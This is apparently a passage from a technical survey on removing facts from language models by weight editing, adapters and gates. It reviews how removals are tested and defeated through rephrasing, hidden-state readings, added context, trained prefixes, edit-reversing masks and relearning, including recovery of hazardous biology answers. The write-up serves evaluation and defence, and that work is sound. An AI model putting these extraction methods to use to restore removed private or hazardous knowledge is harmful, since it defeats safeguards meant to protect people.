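In what Li and colleagues call self-improvement, the model writes its own refusals before the edit. With 20 world facts on Llama-2, this reduced AlphaEdit's overlap on reworded questions from 0.21 to 0.10, while overlap on retained facts fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.70. For WISE, overlap fell from 0.56 to 0.48 on reworded questions but rose from 0.26 to 0.46 on the original wording. Twenty participants also rated the answers, and only those that withheld the fact were counted. With self-improvement, participants found both methods' refusals more relevant to the question, and they trusted AlphaEdit's refusals more and WISE's slightly less.

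The other improvement helps ROME and MEMIT, which broke down when Li and colleagues applied them to dozens of facts. Many removals can share one refusal, whereas ordinary edits each need their own answer, so Li and colleagues joined several questions into one text and edited the model to refuse it. The table shows the overlap scores for 80 world facts on Llama-2.

| Questions per edit | Number of edits | ROME, forgotten / retained | MEMIT, forgotten / retained |
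|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.70 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.61 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.83 |

Merging five questions into each edit brings both methods level with AlphaEdit, but the useful range is narrow. Merging two still ruins the model, and merging ten leaves it able to give most of the answers the edits were meant to remove. An operator would have to find the right number for each model by trial and error. Merging also doesn't work for false answers, which differ from one question to the next.

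### Other edit targets, and removal without editing

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used ROME, WISE and IKE to remove 10% of TOFU's fictional authors from Llama-2-7B. They tried the word "dummy", a false answer and an evasive answer written by GPT-4 as target answers. IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing) steers the model towards the new answer by placing worked examples before each prompt, without changing any weights.

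To measure forgetting, Hossain and Kagal compared how strongly the changed model and a model trained without the authors to be forgotten prefer correct answers to wrong ones. They counted a removal as successful if a statistical test gave a p-value above 0.05, which only means that the test found no clear difference between the two models.

| Method and target | p-value for forgetting | Utility |
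|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the authors | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| IKE, false answer | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| WISE, false answer | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.603 |
| Gradient difference | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.589 |
| Refusal training | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.538 |

Only ROME with "dummy" and IKE with false answers passed. ROME damaged the model badly, and with the longer targets the edited model often produced no output. IKE disrupted answers about the other fictional authors, who were not targets for removal. Overlap on those authors was 0.29, compared with 0.98 for the reference model, so Hossain and Kagal seem generous in considering IKE's utility comparable to the reference model's. The result for WISE is weak evidence about the method, because the implementation didn't apply the edits when the model generated text.

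### Removing everything about one person

MEMIT may only partly remove the facts about one person if the facts' new values conflict. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues address this by making the new values agree (*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, 2026).

Their method, CAE, takes facts about the person from Wikidata, a public database, and turns them into prompts with paraphrases. It keeps the prompts whose keys cover the main directions, typically about 70. For each prompt $j$, it then searches for a shift $\delta_j$ of the hidden state $h_j$ that makes the model say it doesn't know. An added penalty pulls each shifted state towards the average of the earlier ones:

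$$\lambda \left\| (h_j + \delta_j) - \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=1}^{j-1}(h_k + \delta_k) \right\|^2$$

MEMIT's formula turns the shifts into a weight change. Han and colleagues tested CAE on RWKU's 100 public figures, removing knowledge of each person from a fresh copy of the model. They also compared training the whole model with training a low-rank adapter. The table shows scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The questions about each person include adversarial ones.

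| Method | Questions about the person | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| NPO, whole model | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| NPO, adapter | 69.7 | 86.7 |
| Refusal training, whole model | 33.1 | 67.4 |
| Refusal training, adapter | 60.5 | 81.9 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 |

CAE makes the model forget more than any other method that changes weights. Han and colleagues overstate its lead when they say it outperforms the prompt-based methods, because instructions in the prompt lowered the score on the target facts even further. CAE also lowers the score on neighbouring facts by 18.5 points. On Llama-3.1, its average over forgetting and neighbours is 72.4, barely above the 71.7 for NPO applied to the whole model.

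The penalty's own contribution is uncertain. Varying $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.2 made little difference, and the comparison with MEMIT also reflects CAE's selection of prompts. CAE did worse on questions that don't name the person, as expected for an edit keyed to the name.

### Where the studies disagree

In the RWKU results, adapters forget far less than edits. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) found the opposite for single facts from Wikidata. It compared rank-16 adapters with AlphaEdit and WISE, after searching for the best learning rate for each method. The table converts its results into overlap with the correct answer, for forgotten and retained facts.

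| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| NPO adapter | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 0.72 |
| NEDS adapter | 0.00 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 0.84 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.37 |
| WISE | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.22 |

NEDS, the method of Dahal and colleagues, adds ordinary training on about ten neighbouring facts to NPO. Both adapters beat both editing methods on forgetting and retention. NPO's retained score on Llama is higher than before the removal, so it probably reflects answer style as well as knowledge. Still, the Mistral results show that a low-rank adapter can suppress a fact almost completely, and the weak adapters on RWKU may have had unsuitable training settings. On commonsense relations, such as what an object is used for, the editing methods did better than gradient ascent and NPO.

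Results for ROME also conflict. In *GROM*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) used it to remove 5% of TOFU's authors from Llama-2-7B, and utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. Hossain and Kagal used ROME to remove 10% from the same kind of model, which left utility at 0.153. The smaller request explains some of the difference. Batorski and colleagues also computed ROME's covariance matrix from TOFU's retained data instead of general text, which would protect the other authors better. In a different test with 50 zsRE facts, their version of ROME removed practically nothing (the score was 32.8 before and after). ROME succeeds on nearly all single CounterFact edits, so a test's set-up can evidently determine whether it looks destructive, useful or ineffective.

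Some findings hold across the studies. Dozens of separate ROME edits that substitute a refusal or false answer ruin a model unless the operator takes special measures. AlphaEdit tends to protect general knowledge better than facts close to the forget set. WISE retained little knowledge on Mistral in both studies that tested it there. Every method either fell short of near-complete forgetting or lost retained knowledge in at least one test. An operator therefore can't pick a method from a published ranking and has to try the candidates on the model in question.

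### What should decide the choice

An operator should first ask whether other people will receive the weights. If so, the only options are a weight edit or a merged adapter, because recipients can detach a gated adapter. If users only reach the model through a server, a gated adapter is also an option.

| Option | Best suited to | Retained data needed | Extra cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME or MEMIT | One fact, or a batch of separate facts | Statistics from general text | None |
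| CAE | Everything about one person | Statistics from general text | None |
| Merged adapter | A domain, or a fact with important neighbours | Usually examples close to the target | None |
| Gated adapter, WISE or GRACE | Requests that arrive over time | None for O3 | A detector or a lookup |
| IKE | A temporary fix on a served model | Worked examples | A longer prompt |

**One fact or a domain.** ROME and similar editors need each fact stated as a subject, relation and answer, so they can't work directly on a novel or a collection of hazardous texts. A trained adapter can, and so can GROM, a computed edit from Batorski and colleagues. GROM uses a least-squares formula like MEMIT's but collects keys at every token of the text to forget, along with keys from retained text. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 73% to 29% and MMLU accuracy from 65% to 55%. NPO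 lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 27% but reduced MMLU accuracy to 51%.

Speed matters mainly for such large requests. For 5% of TOFU, ROME took 0.6 minutes and the trained methods took 2.4 to 3.3 minutes. GROM took 0.3 minutes to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels, while the trained methods took 27 to 63 minutes.

**Number of requests.** Damage from successive edits accumulates and can affect the model's knowledge of people no request has mentioned. When Han and colleagues removed knowledge of five public figures one after another, the first three removals lowered the model's score on the fourth from 0.85 to 0.26. A batch edit avoids some of this damage, but only if the requests can be delayed and processed together.

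General text is enough retained data for a standard edit, but it protects specialised or fine-tuned knowledge poorly, as the contracts suggest. An operator who has examples of such knowledge should use them, either in an edit's covariance matrix or in an adapter's training. The success of NEDS suggests that even a few close neighbours help. Without such examples, a gate protects better, provided the detector works.

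**Reversibility.** Edits are easier to undo than their reputation suggests. ROME's change to a 4096 by 4096 matrix consists of two vectors, so the operator can store 8,192 numbers and subtract their product later. Withdrawing one request from a batch is harder because the requests share a formula. Batorski and colleagues derive exactly what request $i$ contributed to GROM's change $P$:

$$\Delta P_i = P - P_{-i}$$

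Here $P_{-i}$ is the change computed without that request. The method computes the difference from a matrix inverse that is already available. Subtracting this difference withdraws the request exactly if the edit covers one layer. If it covers several, the operator has to recompute the later layers because their keys depended on the earlier changes. If each request has its own gated adapter, the operator can just delete that adapter, but this isn't possible with O3 because its requests share a single adapter.

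**Computation at inference.** Weight edits and merged adapters add no computation, and O3 adds about 5.6% in its published test. IKE can add much more. If its examples take up 600 tokens and the question 20, the model has to process 31 times as much text as for the question alone.

The five studies behind these criteria used open models with one to eight billion parameters. None tested a removal in a product with real users, where the rate of false alarms would matter most.

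### A phone number in an open-weight model

A developer about to publish a model's weights might find that the model outputs a private person's phone number. A ROME edit with a refusal as its target is a sensible first attempt, since it only has to change one fact and needs no retained data beyond general text. The person's other public facts are worth including in the tests, because they share the edited key. If the edit damages them, the natural alternative is to train an adapter on the refusal and those neighbouring facts, then merge it. If the person wants everything about them removed, CAE is a better fit than a series of single edits.

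The developer should do this before the first release. Once the original weights are public, people can keep using them, and comparing them with the edited weights may reveal whom the edit concerns. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives ROME's change, $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. Anyone who estimates $C$ from Wikipedia can then recover the direction of $k_*$ and compare it with the keys for a list of names. A privacy request could therefore draw attention to the person who made it. Combining the edit with many others in one update would make the comparison harder, but none of the five studies tested this.

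### A stream of requests to a hosted model

A company that serves a model from its own computers may receive several removal requests a week. Users never see the weights, so suppressing the knowledge may be enough. The company may also have to reverse a removal if the request turns out to be mistaken. A gated adapter for each request, or for each small group of related requests, suits this case because the company can add one without changing the others and delete it later. The company must measure how often the gates open on ordinary prompts, because each additional gate can add false alarms.

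Gates become less practical as their number grows, and a request based on data protection law may require more than suppression. The company could collect the requests and periodically compute one batch edit for all of them. It should start each time from the original weights rather than the last edited version, because MEMIT handles a large batch of edits much better than a long sequence of them. The new edit can then replace the old gates, provided it passes the same tests. None of the five studies tried this combination. The company would also have to keep the original model and a record of every request, including the facts that people asked to have removed.

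## Testing whether the fact is gone

A developer who publishes edited weights needs stricter tests than a company that keeps its model on a server. Anyone who downloads a model can inspect its hidden states and train it further, while the company's customers can only send prompts. The table lists the tests in order of how much access they require.

| Test | Access needed | What a pass establishes |
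|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Prompts | The change took effect for this wording |
| Paraphrases | Prompts | The model withholds the answer for wordings like those in the sample |
| Related questions and added context | Prompts | The answer doesn't come out through the connected facts and contexts in the sample |
| Intermediate states | Weights | One way of reading the hidden states doesn't find the answer on these prompts |
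| Reversal of the edit | Weights, sometimes with a collection of similar edits | One way of undoing edits doesn't restore the answer |
| Brief further training | Weights, or a service that trains the model for customers | The answer doesn't return after this amount and kind of training |

The tests that need weights are pointless for a gated adapter whose files are public, because anyone can detach it.

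### When a recovered answer counts

An extraction test collects a fixed number of candidate answers for each removed fact. Patil and colleagues count it as a success if the true answer is anywhere among them. For $N$ facts with true answers $y_i$ and candidate sets $C_i$ of size $B$, the success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i \in C_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They call $B$ the attack budget. Allowing several candidates makes sense because an attacker may be able to check guesses one by one, as with passwords, or act on all of them, for example by writing to ten possible email addresses. Someone who asked for the deletion of a work address may also object if a known method still produces it in a list of ten.

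The number of answers sampled can greatly change the result. Suppose an edited model answers "Seattle" 2% of the time. A single answer will almost always be something else, but the chance that 20 independent answers include "Seattle" at least once is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%.

Allowing more guesses also makes a lucky one more likely. Someone who has never heard of the Space Needle could list 20 large American cities and include Seattle. A recovery rate for such facts therefore needs a control, such as the same test on a model that never learned them. Luck matters much less for a phone number, since 20 different guesses at seven random digits have about a two-in-a-million chance of including the right one.

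### An early result on GPT-J

In 2023, Patil and colleagues applied such tests to 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, all with one-token answers. They removed each fact separately with ROME, using "dummy" as the new answer. On the original prompt, the edits looked almost perfect, raising the probability of "dummy" by 99.6% of the greatest possible increase.

They then used the logit lens to run two tests on the hidden states. In the first, they collected the four highest-ranked words at each of five layers, for a total of 20 candidates. In the second, they collected the words whose probability changed most from one layer to the next, which can reveal an answer that disappears before the output. Their rephrasing test needed only prompts. A separate model wrote four paraphrases of each prompt, and the edited model answered each paraphrase five times.

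The better hidden-state test recovered 38% of the removed answers, and rephrasing recovered 29%. The test based on changes between layers succeeded 18% of the time even with a single candidate per fact. Allowing more than 20 candidates added little. The table shows how the rates vary with the editing method and the target.

| Method and target | Highest-ranked words | Largest changes | Rephrasing |
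|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| ROME, lowered probability | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| ROME, the same with paraphrases | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 |
| ROME, false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 |
| ROME, maximum uncertainty | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| MEMIT, "dummy" | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| MEMIT, maximum uncertainty | 34.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 |

MEMIT removed facts less completely than ROME. On 454 facts from zsRE, the highest-ranked words included the removed answer 89% of the time after a MEMIT edit with the "dummy" target. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading the change over several layers may make a model easier to attack. But MEMIT's edits were also weaker, which may explain the difference. On CounterFact, they achieved only 87.5% of the possible increase in the probability of "dummy".

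With ROME, the maximum uncertainty target cut recovery from the hidden states to about 2%, but rephrasing still recovered 28% of the facts. With 587 facts, a rate near 28% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the data don't show that this target helped against rephrasing.

The good result didn't carry over because the two kinds of test measure different computations. The maximum-uncertainty target flattens the word probabilities that the original prompt produces in chosen layers. A paraphrase produces other hidden states, which the objective doesn't constrain. ROME's edit, for example, can miss a paraphrase because the shift it adds depends on how closely the incoming key matches the edited one. A false-answer target, by contrast, replaces the old answer at the output for most wordings, but its objective doesn't prevent the old answer from ranking high in earlier layers.

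Even with five paraphrases added to the edit, rephrasing recovered 29.3% of the answers. Adding paraphrases worked only when the test reused exactly the same ones. More aggressive edits lowered the rate, but the model also lost much of the knowledge it was meant to retain.

Results don't carry over between models either. With ROME and maximum uncertainty on GPT-2 XL, checking the highest-ranked words recovered only 6.3% of the answers and rephrasing 4.7%, but checking the changes between layers recovered 41.4%. Passing one hidden-state test therefore doesn't guarantee passing another that uses the same lens. On Llama-2-7B, both hidden-state tests recovered less than 5%, while rephrasing recovered 52.9%.

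### Related questions and added context

A model that no longer gives the Space Needle's location may still name Seattle–Tacoma as the nearest airport. Tests should therefore include related questions whose answers would reveal the removed fact, within the limits of the request. Weight edits are prone to leaving such related answers intact. ROME and MEMIT, for example, are known to fail to update related facts, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the edits suppressing the old knowledge instead of overwriting it.

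Context placed before the original prompt can also undo an edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden. The edited model named Trump when given the direct prompt, but named Biden when the prompt began with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They call this superficial editing. They also tried repeating the old answer several times and putting a short encyclopedia summary of it before the prompt. The table shows how often the summary brought back the old answer on their CounterFact probes.

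| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 56.0 | 59.5 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 34.5 | 74.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 53.6 | 72.6 |

All of these edits succeeded at least 98% of the time on the direct prompt. The percentages in the table overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues kept a probe only if it had already revived the old answer after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or an older method, MEND. The rates for those three methods are especially inflated. Still, the probes show that the old answer can return often even when an edit scores almost perfectly on standard tests.

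All three kinds of context contain the old answer, so they could help someone confirm a guess, but the relapses don't show that a person who doesn't know the answer could obtain it. Some relapses may also be copying from the prompt. However, Xie and colleagues traced the old answer to particular attention heads in later layers, which ROME and MEMIT don't change. Switching these heads off in Llama-3 after ROME edits lowered the probability of the old answer from 57% to 36%, so the heads explain only part of the relapse.

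Models trained to forget have a similar weakness. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested six training-based methods on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They identified the words in each question that mattered most to the model before unlearning, then added a short instruction to focus on those words. This recovered on average 51% of the forgotten answers about recent news, 31% of those about the Harry Potter books and 54% of those about hazardous biology. Sampling several answers to the unchanged question recovered 34%, 15% and 31%.

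The keywords came from the original model, which an outsider may not have. Zhang and colleagues also tried several versions of the instruction per question, which makes a lucky guess more likely on the multiple-choice biology questions. Three independent random guesses among four options include the right one 58% of the time. The results for news and books are better evidence because the model had to produce the answer itself. On all three benchmarks, the method that works like a subtractive adapter had the highest recovery rates, at 83%, 50% and 65%.

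Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report the highest recovery rates from inputs alone in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B with five methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and trained one input prefix per edited model on 1,000 edits whose old answers they knew. On 1,000 other edited facts, the prefix made the model's top prediction match that of the unedited model 80% of the time. This prefix consists of vectors and can't be typed, but a version made of ordinary text achieved 49%. Finding either prefix requires the weights and a set of known edits, but anyone can then use the text version in a prompt.

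A prefix trained on 1,000 facts might also make a model better at answering such questions in general. Baser and colleagues found this in unedited models, where the prefixes raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 55%. The 80% therefore measures how well a prefix restores the old behaviour, not how much of it an ordinary user could still elicit. Their measurements also suggest how the prefix works. It altered the keys that trigger MEMIT's edit, which reduced the edit's contribution to the layers' outputs by 64% to 87%. The reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit is not enough to recover a fact.

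### Reversing an edit from the weights

Someone who has the original weights can subtract the edit. Recent work shows that people who have only the edited weights can often undo it too.

Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, usually fewer than 10% of them. They trained it on many edits at once and tested it on others. With the mask, the model ranked the old answer above the new one in 68% to 82% of cases for ROME and 70% to 78% for MEMIT, across GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen2.5. Without it, the rate was below 2% for ROME and at most about 7% for MEMIT. Since the training never included the test facts, their old answers must have come from the rest of the model. This fits the hypothesis of Hase and colleagues that an edit in one layer can override a fact that other layers still hold. However, ranking the old answer above the new one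 is an easier test than producing the old answer, and the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

Training a mask requires a collection of edits with known old answers. The method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) needs neither such a collection nor any information about the edited fact. A ROME edit tends to dominate the strongest components of the edited matrix, so the method removes those components. In tests on 310 single edits per model, this restored the original next word at best 94% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses the harder problem of reversing chosen edits while keeping the others.

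Edits are also detectable. Youssef and colleagues trained models to name the inserted answer from the edited matrix alone. For ROME edits, the models were right in 91% to 99% of cases, and in at least 87% for types of relation absent from their training. If the inserted answer is a refusal or "dummy", naming it shows only that someone removed something, but reversing the edit can then give the missing answer to anyone who asks the right question. Edited models also assign unusually high probability to inserted answers. In GPT-2 XL, Holmov and colleagues measured an average probability of 0.05 for the original answers before editing and 0.87 for ROME's replacements afterwards.

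These experiments reversed edits that insert a new answer, mostly a false one. Of the targets tested, a false answer also left the old answer easiest to read in GPT-J's hidden states, so the reversal rates may not apply to removals that use the maximum-uncertainty target. The rates are still high enough that a developer who publishes a model edited with ROME or MEMIT should run these reversals before claiming that the fact is erased.

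### Training the model again

Further training can unintentionally bring back an answer, for instance when a customer adapts a published model to a new task. Researchers call the return of removed knowledge relearning.

The simplest test is to train the model on the forget set again. Any model would learn the fact this way, so the unlearned model has to be compared with one that never saw it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the test to Llama-2 on TOFU, using a model retrained without the forgotten authors as the comparison. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training quickly regained the answers. The paper's own method slowed relearning, but its model still relearned faster than the retrained one. A method can also score well before the test and do worse after it. On TOFU's smallest forget set, a judge model gave the low-rank method *BLADE* (2026)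 a combined score of 0.97 for forgetting and retention, well ahead of seven other methods, but its performance suffered after a single pass of training on the forget set.

A more informative test trains the unlearned model further on data that excludes the answers to the test questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) formalizes this design. It again uses a retrained model as the reference, since further training on harmless data should not teach that model the missing facts. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) unlearned a set of facts in Llama 3.2 3B, trained the model on 10% or 30% of them and tested it on the rest. Much of the knowledge of those untrained facts came back. With most unlearning methods, some knowledge returned even after training on harmless data. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, varies how closely the training data resemble the forget set but leaves out the information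 needed to answer the test questions. Every harmless dataset weakened the unlearning somewhat, and those closer to the forget set weakened it more.

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* reports such a test. Most methods lowered accuracy on the forget set below 0.40, where random guessing gives about 0.35. After one training pass over similar but different data, accuracy exceeded 0.45, and after five passes it was around 0.5. For a model that began at 0.40, that triples the margin over guessing. With the paper's own projection method, accuracy stayed below 0.40 throughout.

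Comparing removal methods by how much accuracy the model regains after retraining can be misleading. Suppose retraining raises accuracy on the removed facts from 0.10 to 0.40 with one method and from 0.35 to 0.45 with another. The second model regains less accuracy but ends up more accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* therefore compares accuracy after retraining on facts that were left out of the retraining data, and also compares models that had the same accuracy before retraining.

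When only one fact has been removed, there are no other removed facts to train on. The operator can instead train a copy of the model on neighbouring facts, or on text that customers are likely to use, and then repeat the extraction tests. To judge the method more generally, the operator can remove a few dozen comparable facts from another copy, retrain it on some of them and ask it about the rest.

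### Measuring what else was lost

Every edited model should be tested for both removal and collateral damage. Otherwise, a change that does nothing, or one that ruins the model, can look like a success. When Patil and colleagues tried maximum uncertainty with a restricted form of fine-tuning on GPT-J, it caused no collateral damage but also had no effect on the fact, and about 97% to 99% of the answers could be recovered from the hidden states.

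The loss of accuracy from each edit was measured on 100 random facts from the same dataset and on CounterFact's neighbouring facts. The table gives the average losses on CounterFact in percentage points.

| Edit | Random facts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, "dummy" | 0.54 | 3.76 |
| GPT-J, ROME, lowered probability | 0.72 | 8.74 |
| GPT-J, aggressive edit against rephrasing | 4.7 | 27.8 |
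| GPT-J, MEMIT, lowered probability | 0.26 | 3.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, lowered probability | 3.30 | 16.20 |

Neighbours lost between five and thirteen times as much as random facts. A mixed test set would hide this. With 990 random facts and 10 neighbours, the edit in the second row would lower overall accuracy by

$$0.99 \times 0.72 + 0.01 \times 8.74 = 0.80$$

points, which is barely more than the loss on random facts alone. Even the small loss on random facts is less harmless than it looks. Across CounterFact's 21,919 statements, 0.72 points would amount to about 158 facts lost for the removal of one.

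An average over neighbouring prompts can also hide damage. A loss of 8.74 points could mean that each edit damages about one in eleven of its neighbours, or that one edit in eleven damages all of its neighbours and the rest damage none. The operator should therefore check the worst edits as well as the mean. Patil and colleagues had no neighbouring prompts for zsRE, so the losses of 0.05 to 0.13 points they report for it cover only random facts.

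General benchmarks such as MMLU can detect broad damage but are too coarse to measure the removal of a single fact. If 20 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions concern Seattle and an edit makes the model fail all of them, the score falls by 0.2 percentage points, and gains on other questions can cancel that drop. It is better to compare the model's answers to each question before and after the edit and count how many changed from right to wrong, because a net loss of five could hide 60 losses and 55 gains.

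Fluency has to be measured separately, and researchers often use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of an ordinary text. Lower is better, and a model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 20. Holmov and colleagues found that a ROME edit raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, whereas MEMIT raised it only to 17.9 after 1,000 edits. In LLaMA-3.2, ROME raised it from 9.5 to only 9.6, and MEMIT to 10.8. In extreme cases, a single ROME edit drove perplexity above one million. One such case among 1,000 edits would push the mean above 1,000 even if the other edits had no effect, so the mean can make the typical edit look far worse than it is. The median and the number of such collapses are more informative.

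Perplexity scores the model on text that people wrote, so a model can do well on it and still write badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the share of irrelevant or nonsensical answers, and tracked it alongside the recovery rate during unlearning. One version of NPO left much of the knowledge recoverable early in training and produced a lot of nonsense later. None of the six methods kept both rates low.

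### How many trials are enough

A test that recovers nothing still leaves room for a small true rate. If each independent trial recovers the answer with probability $p$, the chance of no recovery in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 trials this gives 0.99%, or about 1%.

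| Trials without a recovery | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single recovery in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the recovery rate to about 1.6%. Whether a 1% rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used. If 10,000 people ask about the removed fact, that rate could mean 100 disclosures.

The formula requires independent trials, and what counts as a trial depends on the claim. To claim that a method removes facts reliably, the operator needs 300 different facts, each with its own removal. All 20 candidates for a fact belong to one trial. Suppose a test uses ten paraphrases for each of 30 facts, and when one paraphrase fails to elicit a fact, the others tend to fail too. The test is then equivalent to little more than 30 independent trials, and the limit is close to 10%. To claim that one particular fact is gone, the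 operator needs 300 prompts drawn at random from those that users would send, rather than slight variations on one sentence.

The limit also does not cover people who search for a prompt that works. Patil and colleagues trained edits on five paraphrases, and the edits worked for those paraphrases but failed for others. Testing only the five trained wordings, however many times, would have missed those failures.

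## What later edits do to an earlier removal

Tests of a removal apply to one version of the model, but operators keep changing their models. They correct or remove other facts, fine-tune on new tasks and compress the weights. Any of these changes can weaken an earlier removal, even if the change is unrelated to the removed fact.

### How a repair can bring the answer back

In the running example, the projected deletion moved the Space Needle's value from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. It also reduced the value of the rare key $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. Suppose that someone notices this damage and repairs it with another projected edit, while $(1, 0)$ stays protected. The value of the rare key has to shift by $(0, 1)$, so the change is

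$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This change is the deletion with its sign reversed, so the two cancel and the layer is the identity matrix again. The layer once more returns Seattle as the location of the Space Needle, although the repair did not include that fact.

With ROME, the repair brings back most of the answer. The deletion had left the rare key at $(0, 0.2)$, so the repair shifts it by $(0, 0.8)$, and the Space Needle's value shifts by the same amount.

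| Key | Projected deletion | Then repaired | ROME deletion | Then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Common (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.2) | (1, −0.2) |
| Rare (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0, 1) |

No algorithm can avoid this conflict within one linear layer. Let $M$ be a matrix that keeps $(1, 0)$ and repairs $(0, 1)$, so that both keys map to themselves. Since $(1, 1)$ is their sum,

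$$M\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = M\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + M\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The deletion requires $(1, 0)$ here, so the three conditions can't all hold. The same conflict occurs whenever the removed key is a combination of other keys whose outputs must not change.

A solution needs a feature that distinguishes the combination from its parts. The coefficient $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 for $(1, 1)$ and 0 for the other two keys. If the layer also received this number as an input, it could subtract it from the second output and meet all three conditions. Real layers have thousands of inputs, many produced by functions of this kind, so exact conflicts should be rarer than in two dimensions. Partial conflicts are still likely among related facts.

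AlphaEdit adds a term for the keys of earlier edits to its formula to limit such conflicts. Starting from the projected deletion, it would repair the rare key by one half without that term and by one third with it. In each case, the Space Needle's Seattle component would return by the same fraction as the repair. The two keys have the same free part when $(1, 0)$ is protected, so the term can't reduce the return without weakening the repair equally.

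Solving for all the edits at once at least makes the conflict visible. If one least-squares problem gives equal weight to keeping, deleting and repairing, the best solution maps the three keys to $(1, -0.33)$, $(1, 0.33)$ and $(0, 0.67)$. Each condition fails by a third, which the operator can see before releasing the model. When the edits are made one after another, the repair looks perfect and the failed deletion goes unnoticed.

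### Adapters and gates fitted to the old model

An adapter is trained on the vectors that reach its layer at the time. If a later edit changes an earlier layer, the input $h$ becomes $h + \varepsilon$, and the adapter adds $AB(h + \varepsilon)$ instead of $ABh$. If the edit changes the weights $W$ of the adapter's own layer by $\Delta$, the input stays the same, but the layer's output gains a term $\Delta h$ that was absent when the adapter was trained. Either change can weaken a refusal or make the model refuse other questions too.

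Projections go out of date in the same way. Suppose an adapter's projection protects a fact with the key $(1, 0)$ by removing the first component of the adapter's input. If an edit to an earlier layer changes that key to $(0.95, 0.31)$, the projection still removes only the first component, so the adapter now receives $(0, 0.31)$ for a fact it should not affect.

How a later edit affects a gate depends on the gate's input. O3's detector is a separate model that takes the prompt text as input, so editing Llama can't change when the gate opens, only what the adapter does once it is open. GRACE compares the model's own hidden states with stored keys. If the stored key is $(1, 1)$ and the gate opens for anything within a distance of 0.3, an edit that moves the hidden state to $(1, 0.6)$, a distance of 0.4, keeps the gate closed, and the model answers "Seattle". Gao and colleagues suggest using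 Llama's hidden states for detection, which would reduce O3's computation but expose it to this problem. Edits above the layer that the gate uses wouldn't affect its decision.

None of the experiments below changes the weights beneath a gated adapter, so an operator who does so has to measure the effect directly.

### When one deletion undoes another

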